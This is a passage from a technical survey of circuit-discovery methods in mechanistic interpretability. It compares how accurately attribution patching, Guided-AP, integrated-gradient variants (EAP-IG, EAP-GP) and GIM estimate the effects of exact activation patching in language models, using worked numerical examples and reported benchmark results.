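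Zhang and colleagues timed exact patches and Hessian-vector products (HVPs) on attention heads in Qwen3-8B. They ran 1,600 exact patches in 14.0 seconds and 400 HVPs in 51.8 seconds, so one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches. Part of the gap comes from batching, since they ran the exact patches 16 at a time and the HVPs one by one.

They also compared whole methods on the 14,336 neurons in each of three MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B. The relative error in the next table is the summed absolute error divided by the summed absolute effects.

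| Method, on name completion | Relative error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One HVP step on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Four HVP steps on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The accuracy comparison is less informative, because even a perfect correction of those 256 neurons could only match patching them exactly. The first row, which matters most for judging attribution patching itself, shows a total error of only 1.5% on these neurons, although the patched activations may lie after the gate.

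### Guided-AP on a single prompt

Most of the neurons in the table have small errors, and on a given prompt these errors often point the same way. Guided-AP uses this as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight random neurons from each group exactly.
3. Take the median of these 64 errors, where an error is the exact effect minus the estimate.
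4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly.
5. Add the median error to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same computing time to run exact patches on the components with the largest estimated effects. The metric was the logit difference between the correct and the alternative answer. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's error was 17% lower on name completion, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. It did better on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for each task. Error fell by 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

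The sample in step 2 needs to be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the total error on name completion nearly doubled, because those neurons have unusual errors. The median also works better than the mean, which a few very large errors can dominate.

For the same reason, Guided-AP can't find a serious false negative. A neuron with a large effect and an estimate near zero receives the same small shift as thousands of others, and any particular neuron has only a 0.45% chance (64 / 14,336) of being in the sample. Zhang and colleagues report that the ten largest effects in a layer were nearly always among the ten largest estimates, both with Guided-AP and with exact patching of the largest estimates, so such misses were rare on these nodes. They didn't run this version of the method on queries, keys or upstream components,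 where false negatives are a greater concern.

### The direction of the shared errors

On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in 43% of cases for name completion, 51% for factual completion and 47% for verb agreement. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether that sign was usually positive or negative. The sign may also change from one prompt to the next, which the method would handle because it fits a new shift for each prompt.

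The direction matters because a shared error affects positive and negative effects differently. Suppose every error on a prompt is 0.02 in size:

| Exact effect | Estimate if errors are +0.02 | Estimate if errors are −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

Positive errors make positive effects look too small and negative effects too large. They also reverse the sign of small positive effects. Negative errors do the opposite.

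Positive shared errors would therefore understate active inhibition, whose removal raises the metric, and negative shared errors would understate dormant inhibition. Without the direction of the shared error, the study can't show which kind of inhibition attribution patching underestimates. The consequences are small for these neurons because, with a total error of 1.5%, a shared shift could typically reverse the sign of only effects that are a tiny fraction of the average size.

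Some of the shared error may be numerical. Every exact effect on a prompt is a difference from the same clean-run metric, so a rounding error in that metric shifts all the effects equally. Zhang and colleagues repeated the final step of the calculation at higher precision. Measured against these more precise effects, the original estimates' advantage on name completion fell from 17% to 10%. The advantage returned to 16% when they also refitted the shift with the more precise values, so rounding in the final step isn't the whole explanation. The rest of the model still ran at ordinary precision, so it's unclear how much of the shared error comes from the linear approximation.

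### Averages over many prompts

Averaging a component's estimates over many prompts removes errors that vary randomly between prompts but leaves those that recur. Zhang and colleagues studied this with attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. Unmeasured heads kept their original estimates.

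| Task | Change in error, Qwen3-8B | Change in error, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Name completion | +5% | +52% |

The gains on factual completion are large, although the measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. Zhang and colleagues don't consider the gains on verb agreement statistically established. Using the measured effects as the averages gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them to correct the estimates, so most of the benefit comes from correcting errors that recur across prompts.

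The 52% increase on name completion comes from a correction with the wrong sign or size. Adding a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues measured only the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so a head's measured errors come only from prompts where its estimate was large. Suppose a head's error is −0.3 on the fifth of prompts where its estimate is large, and +0.1 on the rest. Its true average error is +0.02, but its measured average is −0.3. Adding −0.3 as a correction leaves an error of 0.32, 16 times the original, and could reverse the sign of the head's average effect.

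Results from a second version of the method support this explanation. This version estimates the second-order term for all heads at once by giving each head's patch a random sign before computing the HVP, so that the interactions between heads tend to cancel over repeated trials. It doesn't leave out heads with small estimates, and it lowered the error on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B by about 8%. However, its estimates are noisier than exact measurements. With all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the interactions were typically 77 times larger than a head's own second-order term. On factual completion, this version lowered the error by only 46%.

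Averaged over prompts, the heads' errors agree in sign even more than the neurons' errors do on a single prompt. The net error across heads is 81 to 96% of the total absolute error, so errors of one sign make up 90 to 98% of the total. Attribution patching therefore has a consistent bias on each of these tasks, and it must understate either the heads that raise the metric when patched or the heads that lower it. Zhang and colleagues again don't report the sign of the errors.

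Choosing which heads to patch exactly on new prompts requires only the size of their errors. A head whose error is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest needs no correction to its average, but it is well worth patching on each prompt. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate model of error size to choose these heads. Using it to pick 16 heads per prompt, over a projected 10,000 prompts, reduced the error on name completion by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates using the same total compute.

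## Circuit tests of gradients averaged along a path

Attribution patching takes its gradient at the clean activation, where a saturated softmax or a closed gate is flat. Integrated gradients (IG), an older technique, averages gradients at several points between the clean activation and its replacement. If the points are close enough together, this average gives the exact effect of patching one component alone. Circuit-finding methods built on IG save compute by moving many components at once, which changes what they estimate. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by the circuits they produce and have rarely compared their scores with the effects of exact patches.

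### The average gradient on a straight line

Let t run from 0 at the clean activation a to 1 at the replacement a + δ. At each t, set the component to a + tδ, keep the rest of the clean run's context, and let later layers recompute. By the chain rule, the metric changes at the rate ∇M(a + tδ)·δ. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt

The right-hand side is δ times the average gradient along the line. The equation holds for a patch of any length, even if the line crosses flat regions or isolated kinks such as the one in ReLU.

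In practice, we can divide the line into n equal pieces and average the gradients at their midpoints. For the key whose attention score falls from 8 to −2, the midpoints of five pieces are 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average slope at these scores is 0.0892. Multiplying it by the change in score, −10, gives an estimate of −0.892, against an exact effect of −0.880. Going from −2 to 8 uses the same five slopes and gives +0.892, so the direction no longer affects the size of the estimate in this example.

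| Patch | Exact effect | Clean gradient | One midpoint | Five midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, score from 8 to −2 | −0.880 | −0.003 | −0.452 | −0.892 |
| Query, three positions | −0.231 | +0.002 | −0.105 | −0.227 |
| SwiGLU gate from −8 to 4 | −7.86 | +0.06 | +2.18 | −7.92 |
| Same gate with ReLU | −8.00 | 0 | 0 | −9.60 |
| Gate and second value both from 0 to 3 | −8.57 | 0 | −8.36 | −8.56 |

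Averaging the gradient over five midpoints gives the correct sign for every entry in the table and takes half as many backward passes as five HVP steps. Using a single midpoint can be worse than using the clean gradient. For the SwiGLU gate, for example, the single midpoint is at −2, where SiLU's slope is negative.

### When the sample points miss the change

Almost all of the change in an attention weight happens within about 6 units of score. A patch that changes the score by 10 units puts the five midpoints 2 units apart, so several fall within that range. A patch of 30 units puts them 6 units apart, and the estimate depends on where they fall. If the score drops from 24 to −6, the nearest midpoints are at 3 and −3, and the estimated change in weight is −0.54, but the exact change is −1.00. If the score drops from 27 to −3, one midpoint is at 0, where the weight changes fastest, and the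 estimate is −1.51, but the exact change is −0.95.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, tested attribution methods on small recurrent networks with hand-written weights. In one network, strong saturation made every single-gradient score zero, while IG still gave nonzero scores. In a more saturated network that matches brackets, IG also gave zero for every input symbol. Exact IG scores add up to the change in the output, so they can't all be zero when the output changes. Either the sampled points missed the part of the path where the output changes, or the gradients were too small for the computer to represent.

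In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz worked out how the error depends on the choice of points. Their Proposition 9 compares the average of the gradients at the two ends with the gradient at the midpoint. Write g‴ for the third derivative of the metric along the line. To leading order,

endpoint estimate − exact effect ≈ g‴/12

midpoint estimate − exact effect ≈ −g‴/24

The midpoint estimate's error is half as large as the endpoint estimate's and has the opposite sign. Adding the endpoint estimate to twice the midpoint estimate and dividing by three cancels these errors. This is Simpson's rule, and its remaining error is fifth order in the length of the patch.

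If the score on a key falls from 2 to 0, the exact change in attention weight is −0.3808. The endpoints give −0.3550, the midpoint gives −0.3932, and Simpson's rule gives −0.3805. For a fall from 8 to −2, the exact change is about −0.88, but the endpoints give −0.527 and the midpoint gives −0.452. Combining these estimates doesn't help because both are much too small. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest using the gap between the two estimates to check the linear approximation, but here the gap is only 0.075, while the errors are 0.35 and 0.43.

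The proposition also requires the patched states to determine the output completely, as the states at all positions of one layer do. When they do, the contrasting run gives the gradient at the far end of the same line. A single head's state does not meet this requirement. Every other head also changes in the contrasting run, so averaging the head's gradients from the two runs does not sample the line that an isolated patch follows.

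### Measured accuracy and cost

Zhang and Wang tested IG on attention heads, using a separate line for each head and ten points per line. The table gives the average error for the five most important heads, as a share of the range of exact effects.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 6.6% |
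| Years, GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 32.0% |

On name completion in these three models, IG removes 60 to 82% of the error, so the linear approximation caused most of it. On the other tasks, most of the error remains. Ten points may be too few for the year task in GPT-2 Small, where five HVP steps reached 23.3%. On factual prompts, something other than curvature probably causes the remaining error, as with the HVP steps.

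The compute required grows with the number of heads because each head needs its own line. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. Sharing one line between many components takes far less compute.

### Sparse features

The values of components that don't feed into one another can be changed at the same time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which builds circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, each of which is a direction, often an interpretable one. For each place in the model, Marks and colleagues moved the features there together from their clean to their contrasting values and took ten gradients along the way.

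They found that attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where IG was clearly more accurate. This fits Nanda's original tests. Changes to early activations also pass through the most later layers, so they have more chances to reach a saturated softmax or a closed gate. For most other features, IG has little to correct because patching one usually changes an activation only slightly.

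When the features move together and the gradients are averaged over enough points, the scores at one place add up to the exact effect of patching that whole place. But an individual score equals the effect of patching that feature alone only if the features don't interact.

### EAP-IG moves the whole prompt

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, extended the sharing to every component in the model. Their method, EAP-IG, interpolates between the token embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors that enter the first layer. With e for the clean embeddings and e′ for the contrasting ones, it runs the model on the m inputs

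eₖ = e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 1, …, m

Each run gives the gradient at the input of every component. EAP-IG scores an edge as EAP does, but uses the average of these gradients instead of a single one. It usually takes the average over five runs, each with one backward pass, and these runs cover all edges. KL divergence also becomes usable as a metric, because its gradient is zero at the clean prompt but generally not at the other points on the path.

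Interpolating the input changes the outputs of all the components together. The average gradient therefore describes how the metric responds to one component while the others are also changing. The component's output doesn't generally follow a straight line, because the earlier layers are nonlinear.

An example with two components illustrates the difference. Their outputs, x and y, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt, and we assume that they change linearly along the path between the two prompts. The metric is x + y − xy in a model where either component is enough for the answer, and xy in a model where both are necessary.

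| Metric | Exact effect of patching x | Attribution patching | Both moved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y − xy | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| xy | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

In both models, EAP-IG moves the components together and gives each of them half of the total effect of −1. Attribution patching matches the effect of patching each component alone, so EAP-IG estimates that effect less accurately here. But when either component is enough on its own, EAP-IG can build the better circuit. Exact patching and attribution patching both score the two components at zero, and a circuit that leaves out both fails.

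Moving components together can also reverse the sign of an inhibitory effect. Suppose the activated gate of an MLP unit falls from 1 to 0 while its second value goes from 1 to −3, and each unit of output lowers the metric by 1. Closing only the gate removes the inhibition and raises the metric by 1. When both values move together, the second value averages −1, so the gate's score is −1, which has the wrong sign for the isolated patch however many points we use.

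Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks and found more faithful circuits than with EAP, even though both methods recovered many of the components in circuits that earlier researchers had found by exact patching. They concluded that faithfulness is a better test than overlap with a known circuit. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer than EAP's to the scores from exact patching.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

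To test a circuit, a researcher runs the clean prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the contrasting prompt. Hanna and colleagues express the result on a scale set by the full model:

faithfulness = (circuit's metric − contrasting metric) / (clean metric − contrasting metric)

For GPT-2 Small on name completion, the average logit difference is 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on contrasting ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.05 therefore scores 80%.

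A circuit can score 100% on faithfulness even if it leaves out all the inhibitory edges. Suppose the contrasting metric is 0 and edge contributions are additive. If supporting edges contribute +5.0 to the metric and inhibitory edges contribute −1.2, the full model reaches 3.8. A circuit that leaves out all the inhibition and 1.2 of the support also reaches 3.8, so its faithfulness is 100%. A circuit with all the support and none of the inhibition would score 132%.

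A researcher who only wants a high score would prefer the circuit at 132%, although it behaves differently from the model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark Zhang and Wang used, measures separately how high a circuit scores and how closely it matches the model, but a circuit can still do well on both if the effects of the components it omits cancel out.

The result also depends on how the researcher removes the other edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identified six ways such experiments vary and tested their influence on three published circuits. With a more precise procedure, the circuit for name completion was much less faithful than its discoverers had reported. Faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only between circuits tested in the same way.

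### EAP-GP follows a curved path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that EAP-IG is still vulnerable to saturation because its straight line crosses flat regions. For one edge on the name-completion task, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. Their method chooses a path that is meant to avoid such regions:

1. Start at the clean activation.
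2. Measure the squared distance between the model's output at the current point and its output at the contrasting activation.
3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the current point, and take a step of length 1 in the direction that reduces the distance fastest.
4. Repeat until there are five steps.
5. Average the metric's gradients at the points on the path, and multiply by the fixed difference between the clean and contrasting activations.

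They rank edges by absolute score, keep the highest, and remove components left without incoming or outgoing connections. The table gives faithfulness in GPT-2 Small with 97.5% of the edges removed, which leaves about 810 of 32,491.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 56.9% | 62.4% | 80.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| Pronoun for a profession | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
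| Country of a capital | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Category of a noun | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| Later year | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

On name completion, EAP took 13 seconds, EAP-IG took 50 and EAP-GP took 233. Another table in the paper lists 97.6% for EAP-IG and 99.8% for EAP-GP on the year task at the same sparsity, reversing their order.

### Flat regions belong in the average

A flat stretch of the path contributes nothing to the estimate because the metric doesn't change there. For the key whose score falls from 8 to −2, the stretch from 8 to 4 covers 40% of the line but only 2% of the change in attention weight. Leaving it out makes the average gradient too large, because that average is still multiplied by the full difference of 10. If the five gradients come from scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the estimate is −1.71, almost twice the exact effect. We can avoid wasting sample points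 on flat stretches by placing more points in the steep part and weighting each one by the distance it represents.

A curved path can still give the exact effect if it connects the same two activations. Each gradient then has to multiply the small step taken at that point:

exact effect = sum of (gradient at each point · step from that point), as the steps shrink

EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by one fixed difference instead of multiplying each gradient by its own step. The fixed difference is valid only on a straight line with evenly spread points, and the error can change the score's sign. For example, if an activation has entries x and y and the metric is x(1 − 2y), moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) raises the metric by 1. On a path that goes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1), the gradient with respect to x averages 0 on the first leg, −1 on the second and 0 on the third, so the fixed-difference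 score is −1/3. Multiplying each gradient by its own step gives 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, the exact effect. EAP-GP would not necessarily choose this illustrative path.

The published update rule does not ensure that the path ends at the contrasting activation. Every step has length 1, however far apart the two activations are, and the steps reduce the distance between outputs, not activations. The running times suggest that many edges share a path, since computing a separate path for each of 32,491 edges would take far longer than 233 seconds. If so, the activations of other components would also change along the path, as in EAP-IG.

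The paper reports that using more than five steps sometimes lowers faithfulness, and attributes this to unstable gradients near the contrasting input. A sum that converged to the exact effect would stabilize as the steps became smaller. With steps of fixed length, however, adding more extends the path instead of sampling it more finely.

### What the gain in faithfulness shows

EAP-GP's rankings produced more faithful circuits on several tasks. On verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, its lead over EAP-IG reached 23 percentage points. But Zhang, Dong and colleagues don't compare edge scores with exact patches, so these gains don't show that EAP-GP estimates individual effects more accurately. A less accurate estimate of an isolated patch's effect can give a better circuit, as in the example with two interchangeable components.

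The lead on name completion also depends on the number of edges and on the model. With 98.1% of edges removed from GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG scores 65.1% and EAP-GP scores 65.2%. EAP-IG then falls to 62.5% at 97.5% sparsity, although its circuit contains more edges. Selection by absolute score can add inhibitory edges before the supporting edges that offset them, which is one possible reason for the fall. In larger models, with about 97.6% of edges removed, the lead is small:

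| Model, name completion | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.4% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |

The procedure for assembling the circuit also affects the scores. At high sparsity, EAP often selects a head's outgoing edges but none of its incoming ones. The pruning step then removes such heads, sometimes leaving an empty circuit with faithfulness close to zero. A small error in the ranking can therefore change faithfulness a lot.

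### Variation between prompts and methods

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared edge scores with exact patches for every edge in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion and year tasks. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each edge's effect across prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact effects but often exceeded the mean for EAP scores, even though EAP's means and standard deviations were both generally smaller.

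If an edge's scores were normally distributed, about 2% of prompts would have a score with the opposite sign to the mean if the standard deviation were half the mean, and about 16% if the two were equal. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the random error in the average to a tenth of the standard deviation. Méloux and colleagues don't report how many scores actually had the wrong sign.

They also reran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8.

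The choice of path made an even larger difference in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Méloux and colleagues compared several methods on the year task with a median circuit of 28 edges. The numbers of shared edges below were calculated from their reported circuit sizes and Jaccard indices. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Method | Edges | Shared with the median circuit | Circuit error |
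|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 23 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Average of clean and contrasting gradients | 16 | 13 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 17 | 4 | 0.20 |

The circuits from the two forms of EAP-IG can share at most four edges, yet they have the same error. A faithfulness test therefore can't show which form assigned more accurate effects to individual edges. To find that out for an inhibitory edge, a researcher would have to patch the edge exactly and compare the signed result with the edge's score.

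## Tests of altered backward passes

Integrated gradients takes ordinary gradients at several points along a path. Other methods take a single gradient at the clean prompt but change how it passes back through particular functions. These changes apply only to the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same and the methods use about as much compute as attribution patching. The two main examples are GIM (gradient interaction modifications) and relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RelP*.

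### The three changes in GIM

GIM scores edges in the same way as EAP, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Edin and colleagues change the gradient in three places:

1. At each attention softmax, they divide the scores by a temperature of 2, recompute the weights, and use these flatter weights to calculate the gradient.
2. At each layer normalisation, they treat the scaling factor as a constant.
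3. At each product, they halve the gradient. This applies where the model multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values, or an activated gate by the second value of an MLP unit.

The softmax change is the new one. It addresses a form of self-repair inside a single attention head.

### Attention self-repair

Suppose a head has attention weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0) at three positions, so its output is 1. If we remove the first attention score, the softmax moves all the weight to the second position and the output is still 1. The same happens if we remove only the second score. If we remove both, the head attends to the third position and its output falls to 0.

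With w for the attention weights and u for what each position contributes, the gradient for the score on position j is

∂M/∂sⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(uⱼ − uₖ)

For the first score, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. The exact effect of removing that score alone is also 0, so the gradient is correct here. With a saturated key, the gradient is near zero but the exact effect is large.

GIM gives these scores a nonzero estimate because it aims to measure the effect of changing several attention scores together rather than one at a time. Edin and colleagues justify this with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill. Testing the soldiers one at a time suggests that neither is responsible, because the prisoner dies unless both are stopped.

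This is a reasonable argument for measuring joint effects, but it counts equally against exact patching, which also tests components one at a time. GIM is therefore not a better approximation to exact patching on this example. Edin and colleagues say the right choice depends on the causal question, and they call it naive to assume, as they do, that a change always affects all the interacting scores.

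They looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention weights, in cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal contributions. Every input contained such cases, on average 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The higher-temperature gradient was closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient. Because they selected cases with nearly equal contributions, the results show that self-repair is common, but not what share of a model's attention it affects.

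### Effects of the higher temperature

A weight of exactly 0 stays 0 at any temperature, so the next example uses attention scores of (8, 8, 0) with the same values. The clean weights are 0.49992, 0.49992 and 0.00017. At a temperature of 2, the third weight rises to 0.009, and the gradients for the first two scores become 54 times larger.

| Change | Exact effect on output | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
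|---|---|---|---|
| First score falls to −8 | −0.0002 | −0.0013 | −0.072 |
| First two scores fall to −8 | −0.999 | −0.0027 | −0.144 |

The higher temperature moves the estimate much further from the exact effect when one score changes, but closer to it when two scores change. Patching a single query can change both scores, since a query affects all the scores at its position, and exact patching would then measure the full −0.999. For queries, the higher temperature can therefore reduce a real approximation error, though the QK fix would remove that error completely in this example.

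One advantage of GIM over the QK fix is that its larger gradient continues back to the earlier heads that control the query. The QK fix corrects only the query's own estimate.

The higher temperature also enlarges estimates for a single saturated key. For the key whose score falls from 8 to −2, with one other position at 0, the exact change in attention weight is −0.880, but the ordinary estimate is −0.003. At a temperature of 2, the estimate is −0.177. The gradient to a key passes through two products, and halving the gradient at each product reduces the estimate to −0.044.

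Changing the temperature can also introduce a sign error. Suppose a patch raises one key's score from 0 to 4, and full attention to its position would add 1 to the metric. Another position has a score of 3 and would add nothing, while four more have scores of 0 and would each add 3. On the clean prompt, the attention-weighted average contribution of these other positions is 0.50, so moving attention to the patched key raises the metric. At a temperature of 2, the four low-scoring positions receive more weight and the average rises to 1.41, so the same move appears to lower the metric.

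| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | +0.328 |
| Ordinary gradient | +0.077 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | −0.157 |

The ordinary gradient can't make this error for one key, one query position and a linear metric. The higher temperature also doesn't correct the estimate in the earlier query example, where the scores change from (6, 0, 0) to (6, 2, 5). The exact effect is −0.231, but the higher temperature increases the wrong-signed estimate from +0.002 to +0.017.

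### Softmax normalisation in AtP*

AtP* accounts for the softmax normalisation that makes the weights sum to one, although the original GIM paper says it does not. In Kramár and colleagues' formulas, the new weights sum to one whether the patched node is a query or a key.

The self-repair example makes the difference clear. Removing the first score lowers its weight from 0.5 to 0. If AtP* ignored normalisation, it would multiply this change by the position's contribution of 1 and estimate an effect of −0.5. The published key formula instead gives

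(0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 1) = 0

This is the exact effect. AtP* gives the score no importance because it does account for the weight moving to the second position.

### Halving the gradient at a product

When an earlier component changes both factors of a product, the gradient adds the effects of changing each factor alone. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with a query equal to 4X and a key equal to 5X, whose product is 20X². If X is 3, the product is 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360, so halving the gradient gives the correct value.

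The correction is exact because both factors fall to zero. The next table uses the same product but changes X to other values.

| New value of X | Exact change | Ordinary gradient | Halved gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |
| 1 | −160 | −240 | −120 |
| 2.9 | −11.8 | −12 | −6 |
| 6 | +540 | +360 | +180 |

For a small change, the ordinary gradient estimate is nearly right, so halving the gradient gives about half the correct value. When both factors grow, the ordinary estimate is already too small, and halving the gradient increases the error.

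Write a and b for the clean factors and a′ and b′ for their new values. Halving is exact only if a′b′ equals the average of a′b and ab′. This is true when both new values are zero, but generally not when they come from a contrasting prompt. A split that always gives the exact total is

a′b′ − ab = ½(b + b′)(a′ − a) + ½(a + a′)(b′ − b)

Each factor's credit is its change multiplied by the average of the other factor's old and new values. These credits are the factors' Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could change.

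In the earlier gated unit, the activated gate rises from 0.5 to 3.5 while the second value rises from −1 to 2. The output rises by 7.5, but the ordinary estimate is −1.5. Halving that estimate gives −0.75, which still has the wrong sign. The average split gives ½ × 1 × 3 + ½ × 4 × 3 = 7.5, which matches the actual rise.

To compute the average split, we need the factors' values after each patch. We can take them from the contrasting run if we patch the gate and second value themselves, but not if we patch a single earlier head, because every other component has also changed in that run. A single backward pass therefore can't apply the exact split to every earlier component.

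Halving the gradient can also reverse a correct sign. Suppose patching a head directly raises the metric by 1, but also lowers it by 1.5 through a gated unit, where it changes only the second value. The ordinary gradient gives the exact total, −0.5, if the rest of the model is linear. GIM halves the indirect effect to −0.75 and estimates a total of +0.25. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other.

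The same rule halves estimates for patched attention values, even though a head's output is exactly linear in its values. GIM also leaves the slopes of activation functions unchanged. For the SwiGLU gate that rises from −8 to 4, the exact effect is −7.86, but the ordinary estimate is +0.056 and GIM halves this to +0.028.

### Circuit scores and signs

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the MIB benchmark with four models and tasks that included name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One of the benchmark's measures, the circuit performance ratio, averages faithfulness over circuits that range from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Edges enter the circuits in order of their signed scores, so those that appear inhibitory come last. The ratio can exceed 1, as faithfulness can.

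| Model and task | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
| Average of 11 combinations | – | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

GIM had the highest average on the benchmark's signed measure. On the other main measure, which uses absolute scores, GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07 and EAP scored 0.08 (lower is better). Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may do better on the signed measure because it separates positive from negative edges more accurately.

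The way the benchmark averages scores makes this plausible. Circuits with more than a fifth of the edges account for 80% of the average, and once a circuit is that large, much of its score depends on which inhibitory edges it leaves out. But exact patching gives the correct sign for every isolated effect, and GIM beats it by a wide margin on Qwen, so a high score doesn't show that GIM gets those signs right. GIM may instead build better circuits because joint effects matter more when the test removes many edges at once. This would fit Zhang and Wang's finding that GIM usually approximates exact patches of important heads less accurately than attribution patching does.

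Edin and colleagues object to the absolute-score measure because it penalises methods that find inhibitory edges. A small circuit that includes strong inhibition can fall far below the full model's performance. However, a circuit meant to reproduce the model's behaviour needs its inhibitory edges, along with the support that offsets them.

### Results by layer and model

Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score input tokens, which takes less compute than scoring edges. They measured comprehensiveness by removing tokens one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaging the fall in the model's output. They measured sufficiency the same way but started with the lowest-scoring tokens, so a smaller fall is better. Both tests remove tokens cumulatively, which again favours a method designed for joint effects.

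Edin and colleagues then repeated these tests on the internal representations at each layer of Llama-3.2 1B and 3B and Gemma-2 2B. In the early layers, GIM did significantly better than EAP, EAP-IG and a partial version of AtP* that included the softmax correction but not GradDrop. EAP-IG did slightly better in the middle and late layers. They suggest this is because models rely on attention heads mainly in their early layers, and most of GIM's changes affect attention.

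To see how much each change contributes, they removed one change at a time from the full method. The next table shows comprehensiveness averaged over their six datasets, where higher is better.

| Model | Full GIM | Ordinary layer normalisation | No halving | Ordinary softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
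| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Halving has the largest effect in four of the five models. The softmax change, which is meant to handle self-repair, has the smallest effect on average. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing it improved comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets and sufficiency on five. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

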